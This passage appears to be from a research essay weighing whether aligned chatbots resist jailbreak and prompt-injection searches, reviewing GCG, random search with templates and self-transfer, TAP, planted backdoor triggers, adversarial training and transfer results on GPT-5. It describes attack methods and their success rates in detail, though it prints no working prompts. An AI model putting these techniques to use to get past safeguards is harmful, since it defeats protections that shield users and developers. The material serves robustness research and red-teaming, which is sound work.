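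The two best teams mostly avoided a blind search by comparing the five models. Training had changed the embeddings of the trigger tokens, so the comparison showed which tokens to try. For four of the models, this cut the leading team's vocabulary from 32,000 tokens to between 33 and 62. An attacker with a single ordinary chatbot cannot narrow the search this way.

On the remaining model and one of those four, the leading team also used a gradient to shortlist 1,024 tokens for a random search. The organizers scored replies with a model that gives lower numbers to more harmful text. Rando and colleagues report that on one of the two, the team's trigger beat the planted one, scoring −7.1 against −5.2, and shared no token with it. On the other, the team's trigger scored −7.0, which fell well short of the planted trigger's −12.0, though no other team did better.

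The GPT-2 test would be practical to run on an unmodified chatbot, because each piece of fixed text needs about a million forward passes, fewer than Wang and colleagues used on each chatbot to rank its tokens. Running both GCG and a version of it with random swaps on such tests would show how often each misses a solution of known rarity, and whether the gradient reduces the misses.

Existing jailbreak results provide an informal version of this test, because a suffix found by one method is a known solution for the others. On at least 36% of the requests to Llama-2 in Wang and colleagues' experiments, functional homotopy found a working suffix and GCG did not. The weak-attack hypothesis is correct for those requests, but we can't tell from the comparison how rare the missed suffixes were.

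## Whether aligned models are robust in token space

Planted tests show that a search can miss prompts that exist, but they don't show whether a particular chatbot has any such prompts. The robustness explanation is that alignment training has left few or none.

### Two claims about robustness

A model is strictly robust if no token sequence triggers the unwanted output. But softmax gives every token some probability, so a model that samples its tokens could produce any text after any prompt. The strict definition therefore only makes sense for a model that always picks its most probable token, or with a threshold, such as a 1% chance of the unwanted output.

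Failed searches can't prove the strict claim, though a single working prompt is enough to refute it. If one suffix in 85,000 worked, a test of 256,000 suffixes drawn uniformly at random would still find none about 5% of the time. For 20-token suffixes, that rate would mean about $10^{85}$ working suffixes.

Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2025) similarly argue in *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* that an attack that succeeds on every request proves the model is vulnerable, since anyone can inspect the prompts and replies. They consider any lower success rate open to question without a mathematical proof that the model is robust, and they know of no useful such proof for jailbreaks of frontier models.

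The practical claim is that working prompts are too rare to find within a stated budget. It can be true for one attack and false for another, so anyone making it has to specify the attack, the number of trials, the part of the prompt that may change, and the judge. Most evidence for robustness supports this kind of claim.

### The case for robustness

If alignment training makes a model robust, an attack should do much worse on an aligned model than on a similar model without that training. Carlini and colleagues came close to this comparison in 2023. They tested three models: GPT-2; a LLaMA model trained to chat but not aligned; and Vicuna, which its developers built from LLaMA and aligned by further training. They tried to make each model produce toxic words by changing up to 30 tokens of the conversation. The table gives ARCA's success rates in percent.

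| Position of the free tokens | GPT-2 | LLaMA | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the question | 84 | 61 | 8 |
| Before the question | 67 | 2 | 6 |

ARCA succeeded almost eight times as often on LLaMA as on Vicuna when the free tokens came after the question. Vicuna is a further-trained LLaMA, so the number of possible prompts was the same, and the attack computed its gradient the same way. The main difference was the training, which makes this the best early evidence for the robustness explanation.

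The second row weakens it considerably. With the free tokens before the question, ARCA succeeded only 2% of the time on LLaMA, which had not been aligned, so a very low success rate is possible without alignment training. Moving the tokens reduced ARCA's success on LLaMA by at least as much as alignment seemed to in the first row.

Stronger searches later showed that Vicuna was not robust. Wang and colleagues found that GCG and random swaps each succeeded on 99.5% of requests to a later version of Vicuna. Success in their experiments meant compliance with a harmful request rather than output of a toxic word, so the figures are not directly comparable with the earlier ones. Still, Vicuna probably seemed robust in 2023 mostly because the attack was weak.

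The same experiments provide better evidence that models differ in how well they resist a search. The gradient's rank-biased overlap was nearly equal on the four models, while GCG's success after 500 rounds ranged from 44.5% to 99.5%. Llama-3 had the highest overlap and the lowest success rate. Gradient accuracy, as measured by this overlap, can't explain the differences between the models, although the score gives little information about the tokens that GCG shortlists.

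Random search doesn't use the gradient, but it also did far better on Mistral and Vicuna than on the two Llama models. Wang and colleagues tested AutoDAN too, a genetic algorithm that starts from hand-written jailbreak prompts. After 500 rounds, it had succeeded on 100% of requests to Mistral, 98% to Vicuna, 53.5% to Llama-2 and 17.0% to Llama-3.

So the Llama models were harder to attack with all three searches, even though the searches are quite different. The simplest explanation is that Meta's safety training made working prompts rarer or harder to reach, which is a limited, practical robustness. A model's apparent robustness depends on the attack. Llama-3 looks far more robust than Llama-2 against AutoDAN, but random search succeeded slightly more often on Llama-3 than on Llama-2. The strict claim is false for both models, since functional homotopy found working suffixes for most requests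 to each.

### Templates and random search

Instead of changing only a short suffix, an attacker can also rewrite the text around the request. Andriushchenko and colleagues combined three components:

1. A hand-written template surrounds the request with instructions about the form of the reply. They reuse the same template for every request.
2. A random search adjusts a suffix that starts at 25 tokens. Each step changes a few neighbouring tokens at a random position and keeps the change if the reply becomes more likely to open with an agreeable word.
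3. A suffix that worked on an easy request becomes the starting point for harder ones. They call this self-transfer.

The random search runs for up to 10,000 steps and can restart up to ten times. At one trial per step, this is at most 100,000 trials, fewer than the 256,000 in a standard GCG attack. The table gives the success rates in percent on 50 requests from AdvBench, with GPT-4 as the judge.

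| Model | Template alone | With random search | With random search and self-transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0 | 50 | 100 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemma-7B | 20 | 84 | 100 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100 | not needed | not needed |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 28 | not reported | 96 |
| GPT-4o, own template | 72 | not reported | 100 |

On GPT-3.5 Turbo, the template alone produced the whole result, so the working prompts were ordinary sentences and no token search was needed. On the Llama models, the template achieved nothing by itself, but it may still have helped the random search.

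Andriushchenko and colleagues do not report the same random search without the template, so we can't measure directly how much the template helped. The closest figures come from the ablations described earlier, which ran random search on bare requests. It succeeded on 42% of requests to Llama-2 in Nurlanov and colleagues' test, and on 47.0% of requests to Llama-3 after 1,000 rounds in Wang and colleagues' test. With the template, the rates were 50% on Llama-2 and 100% on Llama-3, so it seems to have added little on Llama-2 and a lot on Llama-3. This comparison is rough because the requests, judges and budgets differed, and because Andriushchenko and colleagues also gave the Llama models a system prompt telling them to avoid harmful content.

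Self-transfer raised the success rate on Llama-2-7B from 50% to 100% by changing only the starting suffix, with the same template and way of proposing tokens. Working suffixes therefore existed for the half of the requests where random search had failed, but random search had not found them. On Llama-2-13B and Llama-2-70B, the success rate also rose from 0% with the template alone to 100% with the template, random search and self-transfer combined. GCG had succeeded on 30% and 38% of requests for these two models in an earlier benchmark, which used different requests and a different judge.

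These results required human effort that the trial counts don't include. Andriushchenko and colleagues developed the main template one rule at a time on GPT-3.5 Turbo. It failed completely on GPT-4o, and adding random search raised the success rate only slightly, so they wrote another version for that model. They also caution that a reply with a perfect score from the judge may not be useful to an attacker.

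"Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks" reports 100% success on every Claude model tested, up to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For Claude 2.1 and Claude 3 Opus, that figure depended on a feature of Anthropic's interface that let users write the first words of the model's reply, which is different from controlling the prompt. Prompts alone, with suffixes found on GPT-4, succeeded on 96% to 100% of requests to four other Claude models but on none to these two. The zeros are weak evidence of robustness, because the interface did not reveal the probabilities needed to search for suffixes on Claude directly.

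### A model trained against GCG

Adversarial training is the most direct way to make a model robust to prompt search. Developers repeatedly attack the model during training and teach it to refuse the prompts they find. The Center for AI Safety used GCG this way to train R2D2, a seven-billion-parameter model.

R2D2's training worked against GCG, the attack it used. In the benchmark that introduced R2D2, GCG succeeded on only 6% of requests, while TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning), in which a second language model writes and revises whole prompts, succeeded on 61%. Andriushchenko and colleagues also had little success with suffixes. Their standard template succeeded on 8% of requests, and adding random search and self-transfer raised this to only 12%, or two more requests out of 50.

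They then noticed that R2D2 had learned to refuse requests followed by an odd suffix, so they switched to a template that shows the model an example of the unwanted behaviour. This template alone succeeded on 90% of requests, and adding random search raised the rate to 100%. The template was less effective on other models, such as Llama-2, so the weakness was specific to R2D2.

Adversarial training can defeat a gradient-based attack by making the gradient useless while leaving the working prompts in place. This can't fully explain R2D2's resistance, because random search, which uses no gradients, also failed with the standard template. Working suffixes probably became rarer or harder to reach. The robustness explanation therefore seems partly right for R2D2 if the attacker can only add a suffix to a request, and wrong if the attacker can write the whole prompt.

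Other defences have failed against attacks designed for them. According to Hofer and colleagues, *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) describes attacks that got past 12 published defences with success rates above 90%. On prompt injection, gradient-based methods were less effective than reinforcement learning and other kinds of search. Testing with only gradient-based attacks would have made those defences look stronger than they were.

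Existing attacks do not defeat every defence. Andriushchenko and colleagues tried their attack, which combines a template with random search, on Llama-2-7B with SmoothLLM, a defence applied at inference time. The attack did not succeed directly, but they did not design a new one for SmoothLLM, so it remains unclear how robust the defended model is. They add that SmoothLLM makes each reply take more than ten times as much computation.

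### Prompts without a request

Templates and requests are meaningful text, so an attack that uses them may succeed partly by persuasion. *On the Hardness of Junking LLMs* (Rando and Vaiter, 2026) removed both. The program had to find a meaningless string that makes a model give a harmful reply without being asked for one.

The search starts with 100 exclamation-mark tokens in place of the user's message. It visits the positions in order, tries five random tokens at each and keeps the best one if it lowers the target loss. The budget is 100,000 loss evaluations, or 20,000 steps, so the search visits each position 200 times. A reply counts as a success if a judge model gives it full marks for both harmfulness and coherence with the target phrase. The table gives the results for 50 targets from AdvBench.

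| Model | Success rate (%) | Average evaluations needed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 52 | 49,000 |
| Llama-2-7B | 62 | 34,000 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64 | 38,000 |
| Mistral-7B | 90 | 18,000 |

These results are strong evidence against the strict claim. They also show that the working strings are not extremely hard to find, since a simple search without gradients found them within tens of thousands of trials. Rando and Vaiter call such strings natural backdoors because they trigger a hidden behaviour that nobody planted deliberately.

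Rando and Vaiter conclude that the problem is harder than an ordinary jailbreak, which is true if the jailbreak uses random search and a good template. But on Llama-2, their search succeeded on 62% of targets, while random search with a bare request and a 20-token suffix succeeded on 42% in a test by Nurlanov and colleagues, despite using two and a half times as many evaluations. The request may make the search harder by giving the model something to refuse. Rando and Vaiter's longer string also gives the search more freedom.

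Part of the difference may also come from how successes are counted. The judge scores replies from throughout the search, and the best one counts. This gives each search many chances to succeed, but also many chances for the judge to give a full score by mistake. Success rates for the final string alone would be easier to compare with other studies. Rando and Vaiter report that the final strings usually elicit the target phrase almost exactly, although a model can still refuse after opening its reply that way.

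The search also reduced the loss fairly easily. At most steps, the best of the five random swaps left the loss close to its current value, even when it didn't improve it. This suggests that no single token was essential, unlike in the optimized prompts that Melamed and colleagues studied. Each token probably matters less in a 100-token prompt than in a short one.

A filter could catch most of these strings, because the models assign them far lower probability than ordinary text of the same length. Andriushchenko and colleagues think the same kind of filter would block their random suffixes. A chatbot with a filter could therefore resist meaningless strings even though the model inside it does not. The filter might not catch a fluent template, which can look like ordinary text.

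### From continuous inputs to text

Before GCG, the main reason to doubt that aligned models were robust was that Carlini and colleagues' image attacks had succeeded in every test. They conjectured that a better text attack would also succeed, because continuous inputs could trigger harmful output and the available text attacks failed tests in which a working prompt was known to exist. Those tests had harmless targets, so the conjecture rests mostly on the image results.

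Image attacks are weak evidence about text attacks because a continuous input need not match any text. A token from Llama-2-7B's vocabulary of 32,000 carries about 15 bits, while an input vector has 4,096 numbers and can carry about 65,000 bits at 16 bits per number. Token embeddings are isolated points in this space, and most vectors an attack can reach are not close to representing any real prompt. Developers also align models mainly on text, so an image attack may succeed because its vectors are unlike anything in that training. If so, its success would tell us little about how the model responds to tokens.

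If no sequence of input vectors can trigger the unwanted output, no text can either, because every token sequence is also a sequence of input vectors. A successful continuous attack rules out this proof of robustness, but it doesn't show that any text can trigger the output.

Later searches over actual tokens showed that Carlini and colleagues' conjecture was right for the open models that researchers attacked most. Those searches also confirmed that text is harder to attack. In the gradient-prediction experiment described earlier, embedding-space attacks on Llama-2 succeeded almost three times as often as a short GCG search. The comparison doesn't show whether the gap arises because few texts work or because GCG fails to find them.

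### Training on continuous attacks

Developers can use continuous attacks to train a more robust model. Running GCG during training takes a lot of compute, since each attack needs many forward passes. Continuous adversarial training instead changes the embeddings directly, in small steps along the gradient. He, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, credit this approach to Xhonneux and colleagues (2024), among others. A related method, latent adversarial training, changes the vectors in a later layer.

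If $H$ stands for the vectors that the training may change, $x$ for the input and $y$ for the correct answer, latent adversarial training looks for model weights $\theta$ that minimize

$$\ell(f_\theta(x), y) + \lambda \max_{\lVert \delta \rVert \le \varepsilon} \ell(f_\theta(x;\, H + \delta), y)$$

averaged over the training examples. The first term is the ordinary loss. The second is the loss under the worst change $\delta$ of size at most $\varepsilon$, and $\lambda$ sets how much weight it receives. Each training step first searches for a bad $\delta$ by gradient steps and then adjusts the weights to make it less harmful. Even this is costly. He and colleagues estimate that an attack of eight steps takes about two thirds of the computation.

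The gradient is more reliable here than in a token search because $\delta$ can change gradually. But a token swap moves the embedding by a fixed distance, and the training doesn't cover the swap if that distance is larger than $\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ is large enough to include many other tokens, the model has to give the same answer for inputs that may mean different things. Any protection against token attacks therefore has to come partly from generalization, and only a test with real tokens can measure that protection.

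He and colleagues tested their methods on classifiers built from language models, with attacks that add a suffix of real tokens. They froze the model and trained a small correction to its internal vectors. Correcting only the last token in the last layer did little, but correcting a window of suffix positions in an earlier layer substantially reduced the attack's success. They prove a bound that partly explains this difference. Attention carries changes from the other suffix positions to the last one, so correcting only the last position doesn't generally remove them. Correcting a window also helped when the adversarial tokens came before or inside the text.

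So training on continuous changes can protect a classifier against some discrete attacks. A chatbot is a harder case, because it can produce a harmful reply in many forms, while a classifier chooses from a few labels. If attacks succeeded less often on a chatbot trained this way, the training may have made working token sequences rarer, or it may have flattened the loss so that a search gets less guidance. Running random search and some template attacks on the trained model, as Andriushchenko and colleagues did with R2D2, would help distinguish between these explanations.

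### Results on GPT-5

Hofer and colleagues recently compared GCG with TAP on a frontier model, though they tested prompt injection instead of jailbreaks. They used 80 pairs of a user's task and an attacker's instruction. TAP needs no access to the target's weights. One language model writes candidate texts, another scores the target's responses, and TAP keeps the most promising candidates to revise.

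When each method had to find one text that works for many tasks on Qwen3-4B, TAP succeeded in 45.2% of runs and GCG in 24.1%. With a separate search for each task, the rates were 44.6% and 23.0%. GCG therefore missed many texts that work. Hofer and colleagues attribute the gap partly to unstable optimization in GCG and partly to the importance of meaning in this kind of attack.

GPT-5, OpenAI's 2025 model, was much harder to attack. The two versions of TAP succeeded in 4.7% and 4.5% of runs, and strings that GCG had found on open models succeeded in less than 1%. GPT-5 often responded with a clarifying question instead of acting on the injected instruction. Most successful attacks presented the unwanted action as a normal part of the user's task. Claims of special authority, which worked well on Qwen, usually failed.

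Hofer and colleagues also report that the TAP version with one text for many tasks broke 30% of the combinations at least once in four attempts. These attempts can't be single runs, because the average success rate was 4.7%, and the share of combinations that succeed at least once in four runs is at most four times that, or 18.8%. Each attempt was probably a separate search whose result they tested six times, for 24 runs per combination. On that reading, an average of 4.7% over 1,920 runs means about 90 successes. The 24 combinations that make up the 30% would then average just under four successes each in 24 runs, which is quite possible.

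An attacker with one attempt would usually fail against GPT-5, but an attacker with two dozen attempts would have succeeded at least once on nearly a third of the combinations. Practical robustness therefore depends on both the model and how many attempts the system allows.

Measured robustness also depends on the model that writes the attacks. When Hofer and colleagues replaced GPT-5 with the smaller GPT-5-mini as the attacker, the success rate of attacks that use one text for many tasks fell from 4.7% to 0.4% on GPT-5 and from 45.2% to 10.7% on Qwen3-4B. Testing with only the weaker attacker would have made both targets look much more robust, and a stronger attacker than GPT-5 might raise the success rates further.

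With Hofer and colleagues' settings, TAP could also write only about a hundred candidates per search, compared with 204,800 trials for each GCG search on Qwen. TAP's low success on GPT-5 is good evidence that working texts are hard to find with so few candidates, but it doesn't show how GPT-5 would do against a search thousands of times longer.

GCG's failure on GPT-5 is even weaker evidence of robustness, because GCG never searched on GPT-5. To study transfer more closely, Hofer and colleagues took strings that had worked on Qwen3-4B and tried them on seven other models, using 20 task combinations. The table gives the success rates, in percent, for strings found for one task and for strings found for many.

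| Model | One task | Many tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (source) | 61.3 | 47.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7 | 36.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4 | 29.6 |
| Qwen3-235B with reasoning | 21.7 | 22.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9 | 7.7 |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | under 2 | under 2 |

The strings kept about half of their success on the Qwen model with 235 billion parameters, which is almost 60 times as large as the source model, but failed on nearly every model from another developer. Most of the barrier to transfer therefore seems to come from differences between model families, such as their vocabularies and training, rather than from size. A string that exploits a peculiarity of Qwen can fail on GPT-5 even if GPT-5 has similar weaknesses of its own.

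Comparing the two versions of the largest Qwen model gives a limited test of whether reasoning before answering makes a model more robust. On only 20 combinations, reasoning lowered attack success by about 3 points for strings found for one task and 7 points for strings found for many. Hofer and colleagues did not adapt the strings to the reasoning version, so reasoning might lower success less against an attack that took it into account.

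Only someone with GPT-5's weights could run GCG on it directly. Comparing GCG with random search on GPT-5, using the same number of trials, would test whether the gradient helps on a model that resists most attacks.
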